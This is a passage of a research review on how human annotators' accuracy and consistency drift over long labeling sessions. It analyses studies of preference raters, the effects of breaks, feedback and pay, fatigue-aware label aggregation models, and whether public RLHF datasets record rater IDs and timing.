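Qiu and colleagues also repeated some pairs after a long delay, with the two answers in reverse order. Annotators gave the same score in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their scores never differed by more than one point. Consistency could still decline from this level, so repeats could reveal a loss of care that catch items miss, but a study would need more of them. With 24 repeats from early in a session and 24 from late in it, the share of identical scores would have to differ by about 25 percentage points to be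 statistically significant.

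## Preference raters: a direct test with text and audio responses

Broukhim and colleagues appear to have run the only study of preference raters that reports how scores change with position in the session in enough detail to check. They found stable scores and concluded that sessions of about an hour are viable. Their results rule out a large change in the average score among people who listened to the answers. The evidence is weaker for people who read them, and the published analysis leaves open whether either group's choices became less accurate.

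### Twenty pairs of answers per rater

The 106 participants lived in the United States and were recruited through Prolific for $12 an hour. They read conversations from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, up to a certain point and then judged two possible replies. Half read the replies, while the other half heard them in a synthetic voice and could not skip ahead on the first listen. Everyone scored each reply from 1 (terrible) to 100 (perfect) on a slider that did not show the number, and also chose the better reply or declared a tie.

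Each participant judged 20 of the 100 conversations in a balanced random order. They first took an attention check that paired a coherent reply with an obviously nonsensical one. The researchers excluded the 12 people who preferred the nonsensical reply, which left 48 text raters and 46 audio raters. Only four of the text raters quit early, so selective dropout can't have hidden much change in label quality. Eight to ten people judged each reply.

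### How far the average score moved

The main analysis is a regression of each score on trial number, reply length, the reply's place in the pair, and whether the participant read or heard it, with a separate baseline for every participant and every reply. The slope on trial number was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −1.02 to 1.07). The slope was 0.90 higher for text than for audio, but the difference was not significant (p = .236).

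These slopes are not points per trial, because Broukhim and colleagues standardized the trial number. One unit is a standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 20:

√((20² − 1) / 12) ≈ 5.8 trials

The first and last pairs are 19 trials apart, or 3.3 standard deviations, so the change over a whole session is 3.3 times the slope.

The regression also uses audio as its reference group, so the slope of 0.03 describes only audio raters. A separate model of the audio data gives almost the same slope (0.02). For text raters, the slope is 0.03 + 0.90 = 0.93.

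| | Audio raters | Text raters |
|---|---|---|
| Slope per standard deviation of trial number | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Change from first to last pair | +0.1 points | +3.1 points |
| 95% interval for that change | −3.4 to +3.5 | −0.4 to +6.6 |
| Average time per pair | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Fall in time per pair from first to last | 26% | 44% |

The interval for text raters is an estimate from the published figures. Since the two groups are different people, the squared standard error of the difference in slopes (0.76²) should roughly equal the sum of the squared standard errors for audio (0.53²) and text. This gives a standard error of about 0.54 for text.

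Text raters may thus have grown more lenient by about three points in under half an hour, while the Bing judges' scores rose by an estimated 4.4 points over four hours. The text estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be chance, but it doesn't show that scores stayed stable. Most preference data consist of text, so the text raters are the more important of the two groups.

A general rise in scores may not matter for training a reward model. If a rater adds three points to both replies, the better one still scores higher by the same margin. A change in which reply the rater picks would matter, but the average score contains almost no information about that.

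### Growing errors under a flat average

Suppose one reply deserves a score of 70 and the other 60. Early in the session, a rater misses each score by 4 points, up or down with equal probability. The better reply gets 74 or 66 and the worse one 64 or 56, so the rater always prefers the better reply. Late in the session, the errors have grown to 12 points. The better reply gets 82 or 58 and the worse one 72 or 48. In one of the four equally likely combinations, 58 against 72, the rater prefers the worse reply.

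Accuracy has fallen from 100% to 75%, and agreement between two such raters has fallen from 100% to 62.5%. But the average score is 65 throughout, so a regression of scores on trial number would find a slope of zero.

A stable average rules out some kinds of carelessness, such as many raters moving the slider at random. Audio raters gave an average score of about 75, while random scores would average about 50. If one audio rater in seven had been scoring at random by the last pair, the average would have dropped by about 3.5 points, which is at the edge of the interval. But a bored rater is more likely to leave the slider near 75 every time, which wouldn't change the average.

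Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement using the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. It was about 0.3 for a single rater and about 0.8 for the average of nine raters. But they calculated it over the whole session and used trial number only to correct the average score, so the ICC doesn't show whether raters agreed less on their last pairs than on their first.

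They report a more relevant test in an appendix, which checks whether the gap between a rater's two scores changed with position. The trend did not differ significantly between the groups they compared, but only text raters had a significant trend within their group. The appendix doesn't give its size or direction. A shrinking gap would resemble the Bing judges' increasingly similar scores, while a growing one could come from either larger errors or more confidence. With about eight groups tested, the one significant result could also be due to chance.

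The data are public, so anyone could measure agreement by position in the session, for example by checking how often each rater gave the higher score to the same reply as most other raters in their group. Splitting every session in half gives about 900 choices in each half. If raters match the majority around 70% of the time, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points but would probably miss a fall of two or three.

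The spread of scores around each reply's average is a more sensitive measure. With about 3,600 scores in total, a 7% increase in that spread from the first half to the second would be detectable under ideal conditions. But a larger spread could mean that people had begun to use more of the scale, so this test would be most useful alongside the one for agreement.

### Session length and speed

Rating 20 pairs takes about 26 minutes for text, at 79 seconds a pair, and about 45 minutes for audio, at 136 seconds a pair. The recorded sessions were slightly longer, averaging 27.0 minutes for text and 47.3 for audio. Broukhim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sessions of about an hour are viable for both. If session lengths were normally distributed with the reported spread, about 15% of audio raters and fewer than 1% of text raters would have worked for at least an hour. For text, they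 are therefore extrapolating to about twice the average session length.

It is also an extrapolation to more than twice the number of judgments. A text rater who works for an hour at 79 seconds a pair judges about 45 pairs, or more if the pace keeps rising. Audio raters spend much of their time listening, so an hour of audio may be less tiring than an hour of reading. Broukhim and colleagues say that future work should find when quality starts to fall.

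Broukhim and colleagues argue for longer sessions because scores stayed stable while raters worked faster. For each standard deviation increase in trial number, the time per pair fell by 16.0% for text and 8.6% for audio. Over a whole session, a text rater would go from roughly 100 seconds per pair to under 60. They interpret this as growing efficiency, reasoning that a loss of effort would have changed the scores. But as the example above shows, a loss of effort need not change the average score.

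Faster reading isn't necessarily careless. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 Prolific participants read pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers blurred the text except where the participant pointed the mouse. Participants who disagreed about a pair read more slowly than those who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds a word), and both groups read about the same share of the words. Difficult pairs probably cause both slow reading and disagreement, so the comparison can't show what happens when one person speeds up.

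In one of Broukhim and colleagues' follow-up experiments, 22 people heard the conversation history as well as the replies, all in a single voice, in sessions with a median length of 46.5 minutes. Ten of the 22 hardly varied their scores (a standard deviation under 10 points), compared with only 7 of the 46 original audio raters on the same conversations. When the researchers split the new group by speed, the faster half's scores showed no detectable difference between replies.

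These raters may have been uninterested from the first pair, so the result is not evidence of a decline. It could also be due to an unlucky sample, as Broukhim and colleagues note, and only 2 of 23 people did the same when the history used two voices. But a person who gives every reply about 80 points works quickly and produces a stable average. Quick work and stable averages were supposed to show efficiency, but they can also come from people whose scores are useless.

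### An earlier figure for decline per hour

Broukhim and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had examined fatigue or practice in preference annotation before them. But at least one earlier paper, Du's *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), reports a "quality degradation rate" for 15 professional annotators who compared answers from language models. Five simply chose between two answers, five used a five-point scale, and five used Du's method, in which annotators set one slider for how much they support an answer and another for how much they oppose it. Whatever is left over counts as hesitation.

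Quality fell by 0.08 per hour for simple choices, 0.06 for the five-point scale and 0.03 for the sliders. Taken at face value, these declines are much faster than those in most of the studies of ordinary labeling. But Du doesn't define quality, give the session length, or report any uncertainty.

The numbers are hard to interpret without a definition of quality. Average agreement for simple choices was 0.67. If quality means the share of comparisons on which annotators agree, a loss of 0.08 per hour would reduce it in about two hours to 0.50, the level expected from guessing. Either the sessions were short, the decline soon leveled off, or quality was measured in some other way.

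The comparison between methods is no stronger, because each group had only five annotators. Each annotator supplied plenty of labels, judging 3,000 pairs, or about 38 hours of work at the reported pace for simple choices. But if four annotators in a group lose 0.03 per hour and the fifth loses 0.28, the group average is 0.08. One person could therefore account for the whole difference between the best and worst methods.

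Du's agreement formula for the slider method also counts disagreement at half its real size. The formula adds up the distances between all pairs of annotators, divides by *k*(*k* − 1) for *k* annotators, and subtracts the result from 1. Five annotators form 10 pairs, but the formula divides by 20, so even complete disagreement scores 0.5. If the quality measure used this formula, the slider group's loss of 0.03 per hour would correspond to a real increase in disagreement of 0.06, the same number as for the five-point scale.

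Broukhim and colleagues' result is therefore the first informative one on this question, though not quite the first published.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Raters are inconsistent even when they are fresh, and any decline within a session would add to that inconsistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough estimate of this baseline. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

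| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 79%, and it would be wider if it accounted for there being only ten participants. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could also be due to chance. Some of the 24 changed judgments may be ties rather than reversals.

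These raters had some advantages over people hired to judge strangers' conversations. They had asked the questions themselves, and the researchers had selected pairs of responses that differed substantially. Du reports a similar figure, 0.73, for simple choices repeated after a week.

Under the two-label model, 68% agreement between the two occasions corresponds to an accuracy (how often a choice matches the rater's own settled preference) of 0.80. About one choice in five would not match that preference even before raters get tired.

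A moderate decline is hard to detect against that background. If accuracy fell from 0.80 early in a session to 0.75 late in it, agreement between repeats would fall from 68% to 62.5%. A researcher would need nearly 1,200 repeated pairs from early in sessions, and as many from late in sessions, to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop.

Scores on a scale are inconsistent too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM where the same person had scored both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of those pairs. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When Broukhim and colleagues' audio raters picked a winner, they scored the two replies 20 points or less apart half the time, so a 15-point shift could undo many of those choices.

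The 20% share may be too low. Ghafouri and colleagues also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. If 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 on average to produce that figure. In the 44 inconsistent cases where the content was identical, the average difference was only 35.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these inconsistencies arise because people have no real preference about a routine greeting, or make one up on the spot. Inattention may explain others, such as the person who gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt. The researchers don't compare inconsistency early and late in a session. If a rater gives "Hello" a different score an hour later, the change may therefore not be a sign of fatigue.

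### Random errors and shifts that raters share

Whether a decline matters for a reward model depends on the kind of error it adds. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people choose one answer over another depends on the difference *d* between their rewards:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, the model learns a reward difference of 1.39. If random errors lower that to 75%, it learns a difference of 1.10. With enough labels, the model will still give the better answer the higher reward, but it will underestimate how strongly people prefer it.

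A shift that many raters share is worse, because more labels from the same conditions don't remove the error and only make it look more certain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case in which people are normally split evenly between two answers. Under strain, their probability of choosing the first answer rises by 0.15. If a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, the overall probability of choosing the first answer is 0.53, and the model learns a reward difference of 0.12 where there should be none.

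Both numbers in this example are assumptions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to look for such shifts but have not measured any, and they say direct evidence on preference ranking is limited. They expect raters who work for long periods with distressing material to favor answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Broukhim and colleagues could not detect this in their study because they removed distressing conversations.

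Raters who make more errors may also be more lenient. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of that difference may be mechanical, since erroneous ratings of an item that most people score near 100 will mostly be too low. The comparison is also between different people, not the same person over time. If individual raters did become more lenient as they made more errors during a session, harmful answers would look safer, and averaging over many tired raters would not correct the bias.

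A more ordinary change would be for raters to rely more on shortcuts over time. Broukhim and colleagues' text raters gave a reply 4.9 more points for each standard deviation of extra length, and both text and audio raters favored the second reply by about 2.6 points. If tired raters judge more by length, or by whichever reply they saw last, these effects should grow from the first pair to the twentieth. The published regression allows both effects to differ between text and audio, but not between early and late trials. Adding terms that let them vary with trial number would be a simple extension.

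de Langis and colleagues' reading records would allow a different test. Their raters often skipped the ends of answers, especially those of the answer they rejected, where they missed an average of 21.7 words compared with 15.6 in the one they chose. Each rater judged ten pairs in random order, and three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. Although the paper reports no results by position, the public data could show whether people skip more, or reread less, by the tenth pair.

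The same data could show whether raters' choices get worse over a session. Raters matched the label in the original dataset 59% of the time. Comparing the first five pairs with the last five gives about 1,500 choices in each group, enough to detect a drop of about five percentage points in that rate. But ten pairs make a short session, so finding no drop would be weak evidence about people who rate answers all afternoon.

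## Experiments with breaks, varied tasks, feedback and pay

Records of ordinary work can show that labels drift over time, but rarely why, because people gain practice while some tire and others quit. Researchers can get closer to the cause by changing one working condition, such as adding breaks, and comparing the results with unchanged work. If fatigue lowers quality, a good break should improve the labels that follow it. The experiments on breaks found much clearer effects on how long people kept working than on their accuracy.

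### Comics and games between tasks

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested breaks short enough to fit between two small tasks. They hired Mechanical Turk workers for three jobs: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether to merge entries in a knowledge base, and identifying the subjects of images with quick yes/no answers. In each job, 30 workers had no breaks, 30 occasionally got a comic to read, and 30 got a game in which they could bet part of their earnings at fair odds. Each queue of tasks held at least an hour of work, and total pay was equal across conditions.

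The published results are coefficients from a negative binomial regression, a model for counts. If the outcome is the number of completed tasks, modeled on the usual logarithmic scale, the expected number per worker is e raised to the sum of the intercept and the coefficient for the break. An asterisk marks a significant difference from no breaks.

| Job | No breaks | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
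| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16* | 25* |
| Merging entries | 13 | 17 | 36* |
| Identifying images | 48 | 22* | 71 |

Comics kept people working longer in the two slower jobs. The game did so only with Wikipedia articles and seemed to make people quit the image task sooner, although the evidence for that is weak (p = 0.042, one of six comparisons). Rzeszotarski and colleagues suggest that a break works better when it resembles the task, and that a game only distracts people from work that takes a second or two per item.

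Workers who got breaks were slightly faster and slightly more accurate on gold items, but neither difference was significant. Breaks may still protect quality, because the two groups did very different amounts of work. Workers without breaks rated only about five articles on average, so most of them probably quit before they tired. Workers given comics as breaks rated about five times as many, so their average accuracy includes much more late work. If accuracy falls with time on task, breaks could improve every late label and still leave the two averages equal. A fair test would compare gold items at the same position in both groups, with nearly everyone still working.

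The same four researchers published a longer study of "micro-diversions" in 2015, with Peng Dai as first author. According to *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions Dai*, a reader's notes on the paper, workers did the same three kinds of job and were offered a skippable diversion about every ten minutes. The diversions were a dice game and a story told in installments. Both raised retention by 20% in the Wikipedia job. In the merging job, the story had a similar effect but the game had none. In the image job, retention was lower at first but higher later.

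The notes report no effect on accuracy. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of methods for managing crowd work, likewise reports that quality was maintained and adds that workers responded faster. Faster responses benefit an employer, but they don't show that workers were less tired. Retention doesn't show this either, since workers may stay to find out how the story ends.

Dai and colleagues considered using a different kind of task as the diversion but chose entertainment. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether an employer could get the same benefit by alternating between, say, images and articles. A drawback of alternating is that people need a moment to adjust each time they switch.

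### Feedback from visible gold questions

Gold items usually look like ordinary work, and workers never learn how they did on them. With visible gold, workers see their results, so each item trains workers as well as testing them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) tried this in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* with Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around every face in a photograph. The photographs had up to 14 faces, and workers drew less accurate boxes and missed more faces as the number grew.

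Of the five standard remedies the researchers tried, only inserting visible gold questions at regular intervals improved quality. The other four were paying for each face, paying a bonus after the task, splitting the task into parts, and having workers improve one another's boxes.

They then refined the method. Testing workers both at the start and throughout the job sustained quality better than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses tied to the results helped further. The final version adjusted the testing as people worked and sorted them into tiers with different consequences. It improved accuracy by 7.5% over work without visible gold and by 5.7% over a basic version. The basic version alone therefore improved accuracy by less than 2%, so most of the gain came from the refinements.

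The decline in this study is related to effort per item, not time on task. A worker may draw the fourteenth box carelessly even on the first photograph of the day. Faces in a crowd also tend to be smaller, so part of the decline may come from harder images. The benefit of continued testing suggests that a single test at the start isn't enough, but workers tested throughout may also have learned more.

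Training through feedback can help even people who aren't tired. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an experiment on four kinds of crowd task in which training improved performance by 5% and time by 40%. To show that feedback also prevents a decline, researchers would have to find that its benefit grows toward the end of a session. A constant benefit would mean that feedback improved the work overall without slowing its decline.

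Common rules for the number of gold items make it difficult to compare accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention one rule of thumb, from research on tasks such as guessing prices, that sets the number at the square root of a worker's total labels. A worker who gives 400 labels would get 20 gold items, or ten in each half. A researcher would need about 70 such workers to detect a fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85. The rule is meant for estimating one overall quality score per worker, not a change over time.

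### Pay and the threat of a large loss

Studies of whether higher pay improves crowd work have had mixed results. In the early studies that Hettiachchi and colleagues review, higher pay didn't raise quality, possibly because the pay differences were small or because workers judged fair pay by whatever the employer offered. Later studies found an improvement on tasks where extra time or effort makes the result better. But neither paying per face nor giving bonuses after the task improved the boxes workers drew around faces, even though more careful work should have produced better boxes.

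Pay also affects who is still working at the end. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on using crowds to fight misinformation, cites an experiment by Difallah and colleagues in which a bonus for reaching a milestone was the most effective way to keep workers going until that point. Such a bonus helps researchers by reducing dropout among tired workers, but an employer may end up buying more labels from people who would otherwise have stopped because they were tired.

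A laboratory experiment gives better evidence on whether money can prevent a decline. In *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016), participants watched photographs fade into one another about every 0.8 seconds for ten minutes. They had to press a button for cities, which made up 90% of the pictures, and not press it for mountains. The experiment measured their sensitivity (d′) to the difference between the two.

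Participants did the task twice, with up to $18 at stake each time. In the version with small losses, every press on a mountain cost 25 cents. In the version with a large loss, pressing on one mountain with a green border would cost the full $18. The researchers told participants that this mountain could appear at any moment, but it always appeared after the ten minutes they analyzed. A third version offered no reward. Each row below is a separate group of 17 or 18 people, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

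| First task | Change in d′ per minute | Second task | Change in d′ per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | −0.08* | Large loss | −0.01 |
| Large loss | −0.105* | Small losses | −0.07* |
| No reward | −0.105* | Large loss | −0.003 |
| Large loss | −0.03 | Large loss | +0.02 |

The contrast is sharpest in the third group. Without a reward, sensitivity averaged 2.87 and fell by 0.105 a minute, which works out to a drop from about 3.3 in the first two minutes to 2.45 in the last two. For a person who favors neither response, that is equivalent to going from 95% to 89% correct on each kind of picture. With $18 at stake, sensitivity averaged 3.76 and hardly changed over the ten minutes.

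However, everyone in that group did the unrewarded task first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The second group's results support this, because sensitivity fell just as fast under the threat of a large loss when that version came first. But practice can't explain all of the difference, since sensitivity still fell by 0.07 a minute among people who did the small-loss version second.

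A fairer comparison uses only the second tasks, when everyone had already practiced for ten minutes. The average change was close to zero for the three groups facing a large loss, and the gap between them and the small-loss group was about 3.5 standard errors. This is fairly strong evidence that a constant threat helps practiced people stay attentive. However, the small-loss group had just done the large-loss version, so losing 25 cents may have seemed trivial by comparison.

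Esterman and colleagues attribute the result to how much people still stand to gain or lose. With small losses, less money remains at stake as the task goes on, so mind-wandering becomes relatively more attractive. The large loss keeps the full $18 at risk until the marked mountain appears. If this is right, people's attention declines partly because they direct it elsewhere, not only because they have used it up. This is consistent with an earlier experiment the paper cites, in which performance that had declined over two hours of work recovered when the researchers offered an incentive.

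Ordinary piece rates resemble the small losses, which improved overall performance compared with no reward but did not prevent the decline. For labeling, the closest equivalent to the large loss might be an unannounced check that decides payment for a whole batch. Such a check would be harsh when the correct label is debatable, and workers might leave, as many did when Hata and colleagues set a high acceptance threshold. The experiment also involved ten minutes of rapid button presses, which is weak evidence about how people perform over an afternoon of reading.

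### A preference-labeling tool that suggests breaks

*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) applied feedback and breaks to preference rating. Raters watched pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans and chose the better performance. In preliminary interviews with 12 people who had labeled 36 pairs in about 15 minutes, several said they were bored or mentally exhausted, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

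The FARPLS system repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 pairs and then after every ten more. If the rater chooses differently the second time, a message asks whether they are tired, suggests a break and reminds them to stay attentive. If the choices match, a message praises the rater and mentions that they can take a break if needed.

In the trial, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used a plain interface. Everyone judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats. FARPLS users made the same choice on 89% of the repeats, compared with 79% for the other group (p = 0.005). They also found the work less boring, but spent an average of 31 minutes labeling, compared with 22.5 for the other group.

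We can't tell whether the suggested breaks caused this result, because FARPLS also marks important moments in the videos, charts unusual features of the robot's movement and chooses the order of the pairs. Any of these could make raters more consistent, and so could the 39% more time they spent on the work. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many breaks people took. Comparing raters after the two messages wouldn't isolate the effect of breaks, because both messages mention a break.

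The order of the pairs alone may have raised the consistency score. FARPLS starts with pairs whose two items differ clearly, while the plain interface shows pairs in random order. Both systems draw each repeat at random from the pairs labeled so far, so early pairs have more chances to return. The first 15 pairs are 14% of the total, but on average they supply about 35% of the repeats. FARPLS therefore probably tested its users on easier pairs, which people can judge consistently without being more careful.

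One changed answer is also weak evidence that a rater needs rest. Suppose raters repeat 90% of their choices when rested and 80% when tired, and are tired half the time. A changed answer then raises the probability that the rater is tired from 50% to only 67%. If each changed answer triggered a warning to rest, a third of the warnings would go to rested raters who had found a pair difficult.

Offering workers a break might help even if they don't take it. Van der Veeken (2021), in *Conversation Workflows with Micro-breaks in Conversational Crowdsourcing*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, found slightly higher engagement and work quality when workers were offered breaks, although none stopped to rest. The offer may have reminded workers to be careful or come across as considerate. To separate these effects from rest, an experiment would need three groups using the same interface: one with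 no message, one with a reminder to be careful, and one with an enforced break.

### Giving tired raters less weight

After labels have been collected, a statistical model can still give less weight to the ones that are probably unreliable. Most models for combining crowd labels assume that each worker's accuracy stays the same. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a model, A3C, that lets accuracy change with the number of tasks a worker has done.

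To see why this could help, consider a yes/no item and raters whose errors are independent. The best way to combine their votes is to give each vote a weight of

ln(q / (1 − q))

where *q* is the probability that the rater's label is correct. A rater with *q* = 0.90 gets a weight of 2.2, and one with *q* = 0.75 gets 1.1. If one fresh rater says yes and two tired ones say no, the evidence is exactly balanced, whereas a majority vote would choose no.

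A3C has to estimate these probabilities without knowing the true labels. It describes how each label arises in three steps:

1. Each item has a hidden true label, and items with similar features, such as similar-looking photographs, tend to share one.
2. A worker's attention rises and then falls with the number of tasks done.
3. The probability that the worker gives the true label is proportional to their attention at that point.

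The model starts with a guess about each worker's quality and uses it to estimate the probable true labels. It then compares these labels with each worker's answers, updates its estimates of quality and attention, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. A worker who often contradicts the probable labels after task 200 will have less influence on the items they labeled late.

The shape of the attention curve is an assumption, not something the model discovers. Tu and colleagues use the Poisson distribution, in which attention after *n* tasks is proportional to

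mⁿe^(−m) / n!

and peaks when *n* is about *m*. This single number sets both the position of the peak and its width. If attention peaks at task 100, the formula puts it at only 13% of the peak at task 80 and 14% at task 120. Taken literally, a worker who is right 90% of the time at task 100 would be right about 12% of the time twenty tasks earlier or later, which is far worse than guessing on a yes/no question. None of the drifts measured in real labeling looks anything like this. Tu and colleagues also try a Gaussian curve, whose width can vary separately, but it too assumes a single rise and fall.

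The model is also supposed to estimate how many tasks suit each worker. Tu and colleagues treat λ as the number of tasks after which attention falls, but that doesn't match their formula. The formula sets *m*, the task at which attention peaks, to *N*/λ, where *N* is the number of tasks given to the worker. For a worker with 400 tasks whose attention peaks at task 100, λ is 4. An employer who followed the paper's interpretation would stop that worker after 4 tasks, 96 before the peak.

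The tests don't show that real workers follow the curve. Tu and colleagues report results on the original labels for a version of A3C that ignores attention. It identified the correct dog breed in 87.5% of images, compared with 82.6% for a majority vote, so this gain doesn't come from modelling changes over time. To test the attention part, they simulated new labels on all four of their datasets, with workers whose quality followed the assumed curve. The full model then beat the version without attention by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, which shows that the method can use such a pattern when it exists.

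A more cautious model would allow for the possibility that quality doesn't change. It would be a logistic regression of accuracy on position, with a separate slope for each rater. The researcher could fit it to most of the data and check whether it predicts answers to held-out gold items better than a model that assumes constant accuracy.

Some models cover other changes within a session. *Trustworthy Human Computation* describes one by Mao and colleagues that uses a worker's activity to predict when they will disengage. An employer could use this prediction to time a break, but the model doesn't predict errors. CODERS, a method for questionnaires by Welz and Alfons, assumes a sudden lapse rather than the smooth curve assumed by A3C.

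Models that infer the true labels from the raters' labels have trouble detecting drift that all raters share. If all raters see the same tweets in the same order and gradually stop flagging mild insults, the model will classify the late tweets as harmless and score the raters as accurate. Showing the tweets to each rater in a different random order, or including gold items throughout the session, would provide a reference for checking the late labels.

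## Whether preference and oversight datasets control for time on task

Researchers can't detect or correct for drift unless they know who gave each label and in what order. Few public datasets of preference ratings include both. Companies keep most of their own data private, and Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. He lists several biases that buyers of such data should watch for, including preferences for long answers and flattery, but none that depends on how long a rater has been working.

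Vendors may control for time on task without publishing it. For example, they might cap shifts at two hours, hide repeated items in every batch and drop raters who become erratic. According to Lambert, buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. This helps protect a reward model from raters' inexperience but doesn't address their fatigue.

### Rater IDs and times in released data

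OpenAI's 2020 dataset of text summary comparisons includes a worker ID and a batch name for each choice, but no timestamp. Researchers can use it to check whether a worker's labels changed from one batch to another, but not whether they changed during an afternoon. OpenAI never released the comparisons behind InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained to follow instructions. Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, also from 2022, consists of pairs of conversations marked "chosen" and "rejected". It has no rater IDs or timestamps, so nobody outside the company can use it to study how a rater's labels change over time.

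PRISM is more useful because it links 8,011 conversations with 21 language models to the people who held and scored them, and records when each conversation took place. Participants averaged just under six conversations, so a researcher could compare a person's first with their last. But participants wrote their own prompts, so their scores may change because the topic changed, and six conversations don't represent a working day well.

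OpenAI's PRM800K has the richest records, though it is a different kind of dataset. It contains 800,000 labels for single steps in AI-written solutions to math problems. Each record includes the labeler's ID, the time of submission, the time spent on the solution, and whether the solution was a gold item, which OpenAI gave to every labeler to check their work. A researcher could sort each labeler's records by time, start a new session after every long gap, and compare accuracy on gold items early and late in a session. The record format has no field for the gold labels, but the researcher could use the majority label from the other labelers instead.

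The known answers to the math problems allow another test. A solution that ends in a wrong answer must contain an error, so a labeler who approves every step has missed it. This test doesn't depend on gold items, so it would cover far more of each session.

PRM800K could also show whether satisficing always makes raters more lenient. Bing judges and tweet annotators could save effort by finding nothing wrong. In the second phase of PRM800K, a labeler's work on a solution ended at the first error, so flagging a doubtful step saved effort. If tired labelers choose whatever takes less effort, they should reject more solutions late in a session, including solutions that reach the right answer. Early and late labels should be compared within one round of data collection, because OpenAI chose the solutions for each new round with its latest reward model, so their difficulty may have changed between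 rounds.

| Dataset | Rater and order of work | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | Worker ID and batch, no times | One worker's labels in different batches |
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | No ID or time | None by time on task |
| PRISM | Participant ID and time of each conversation | Early and late conversations, on different subjects |
| PRM800K | Labeler ID, submission time and time spent | Early and late accuracy within a session |
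| *Bias in the Loop* | Time spent on each screen, but not the random order | Different working conditions, but not early and late items |

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of PRM800K by position. Such an analysis would still miss work that a labeler did elsewhere, and the Bing session clock may have missed it too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often have timestamps and sometimes rater IDs, but usually lack records of breaks, workload and earlier assignments.

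If a dataset has no usable records, researchers can relabel part of it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students label 720 items from Anthropic's data for *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. Each student labeled 40 conversations twice at different times, once by scoring single answers from 1 to 5 and once by choosing the better of two answers or neither.

A student's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores in 60% of cases, and two students who compared the same pair made the same choice in 59%. Many of the mismatches involved a tie. Students chose one answer after scoring the other higher in only 12% of cases, while two students chose opposite answers in 19%. The students were therefore slightly more consistent with themselves than with one another. The change from scoring to choosing may explain part of their inconsistency with themselves,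 so these figures don't isolate how far a person's judgment shifts between occasions.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

The agreement score of the latest HelpSteer release could not reveal a decline in label quality even if every label had a recorded time. The release, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, contains 40,476 pairs of answers. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The team kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the pair if even those differed widely.

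This procedure almost guarantees high agreement. If five people chose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three would make the same choice, so the three retained labels would always agree. With six steps instead of two choices, agreement is no longer guaranteed, but the selection still favors it. The reported weighted kappa of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people worked. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

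Filtering works well against isolated lapses. If one rater of five stops reading, the other four usually outvote them. But if three of the five drift in the same way, filtering may discard the two who are still careful.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters hired through Scale AI mostly judged one answer "better", while those hired through Translated, which supplied the multilingual labels, more often gave judgments close to a tie. These patterns could come from habits shared within each group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation involves fatigue, but the pattern shows that differences between whole groups can pass through the filter.

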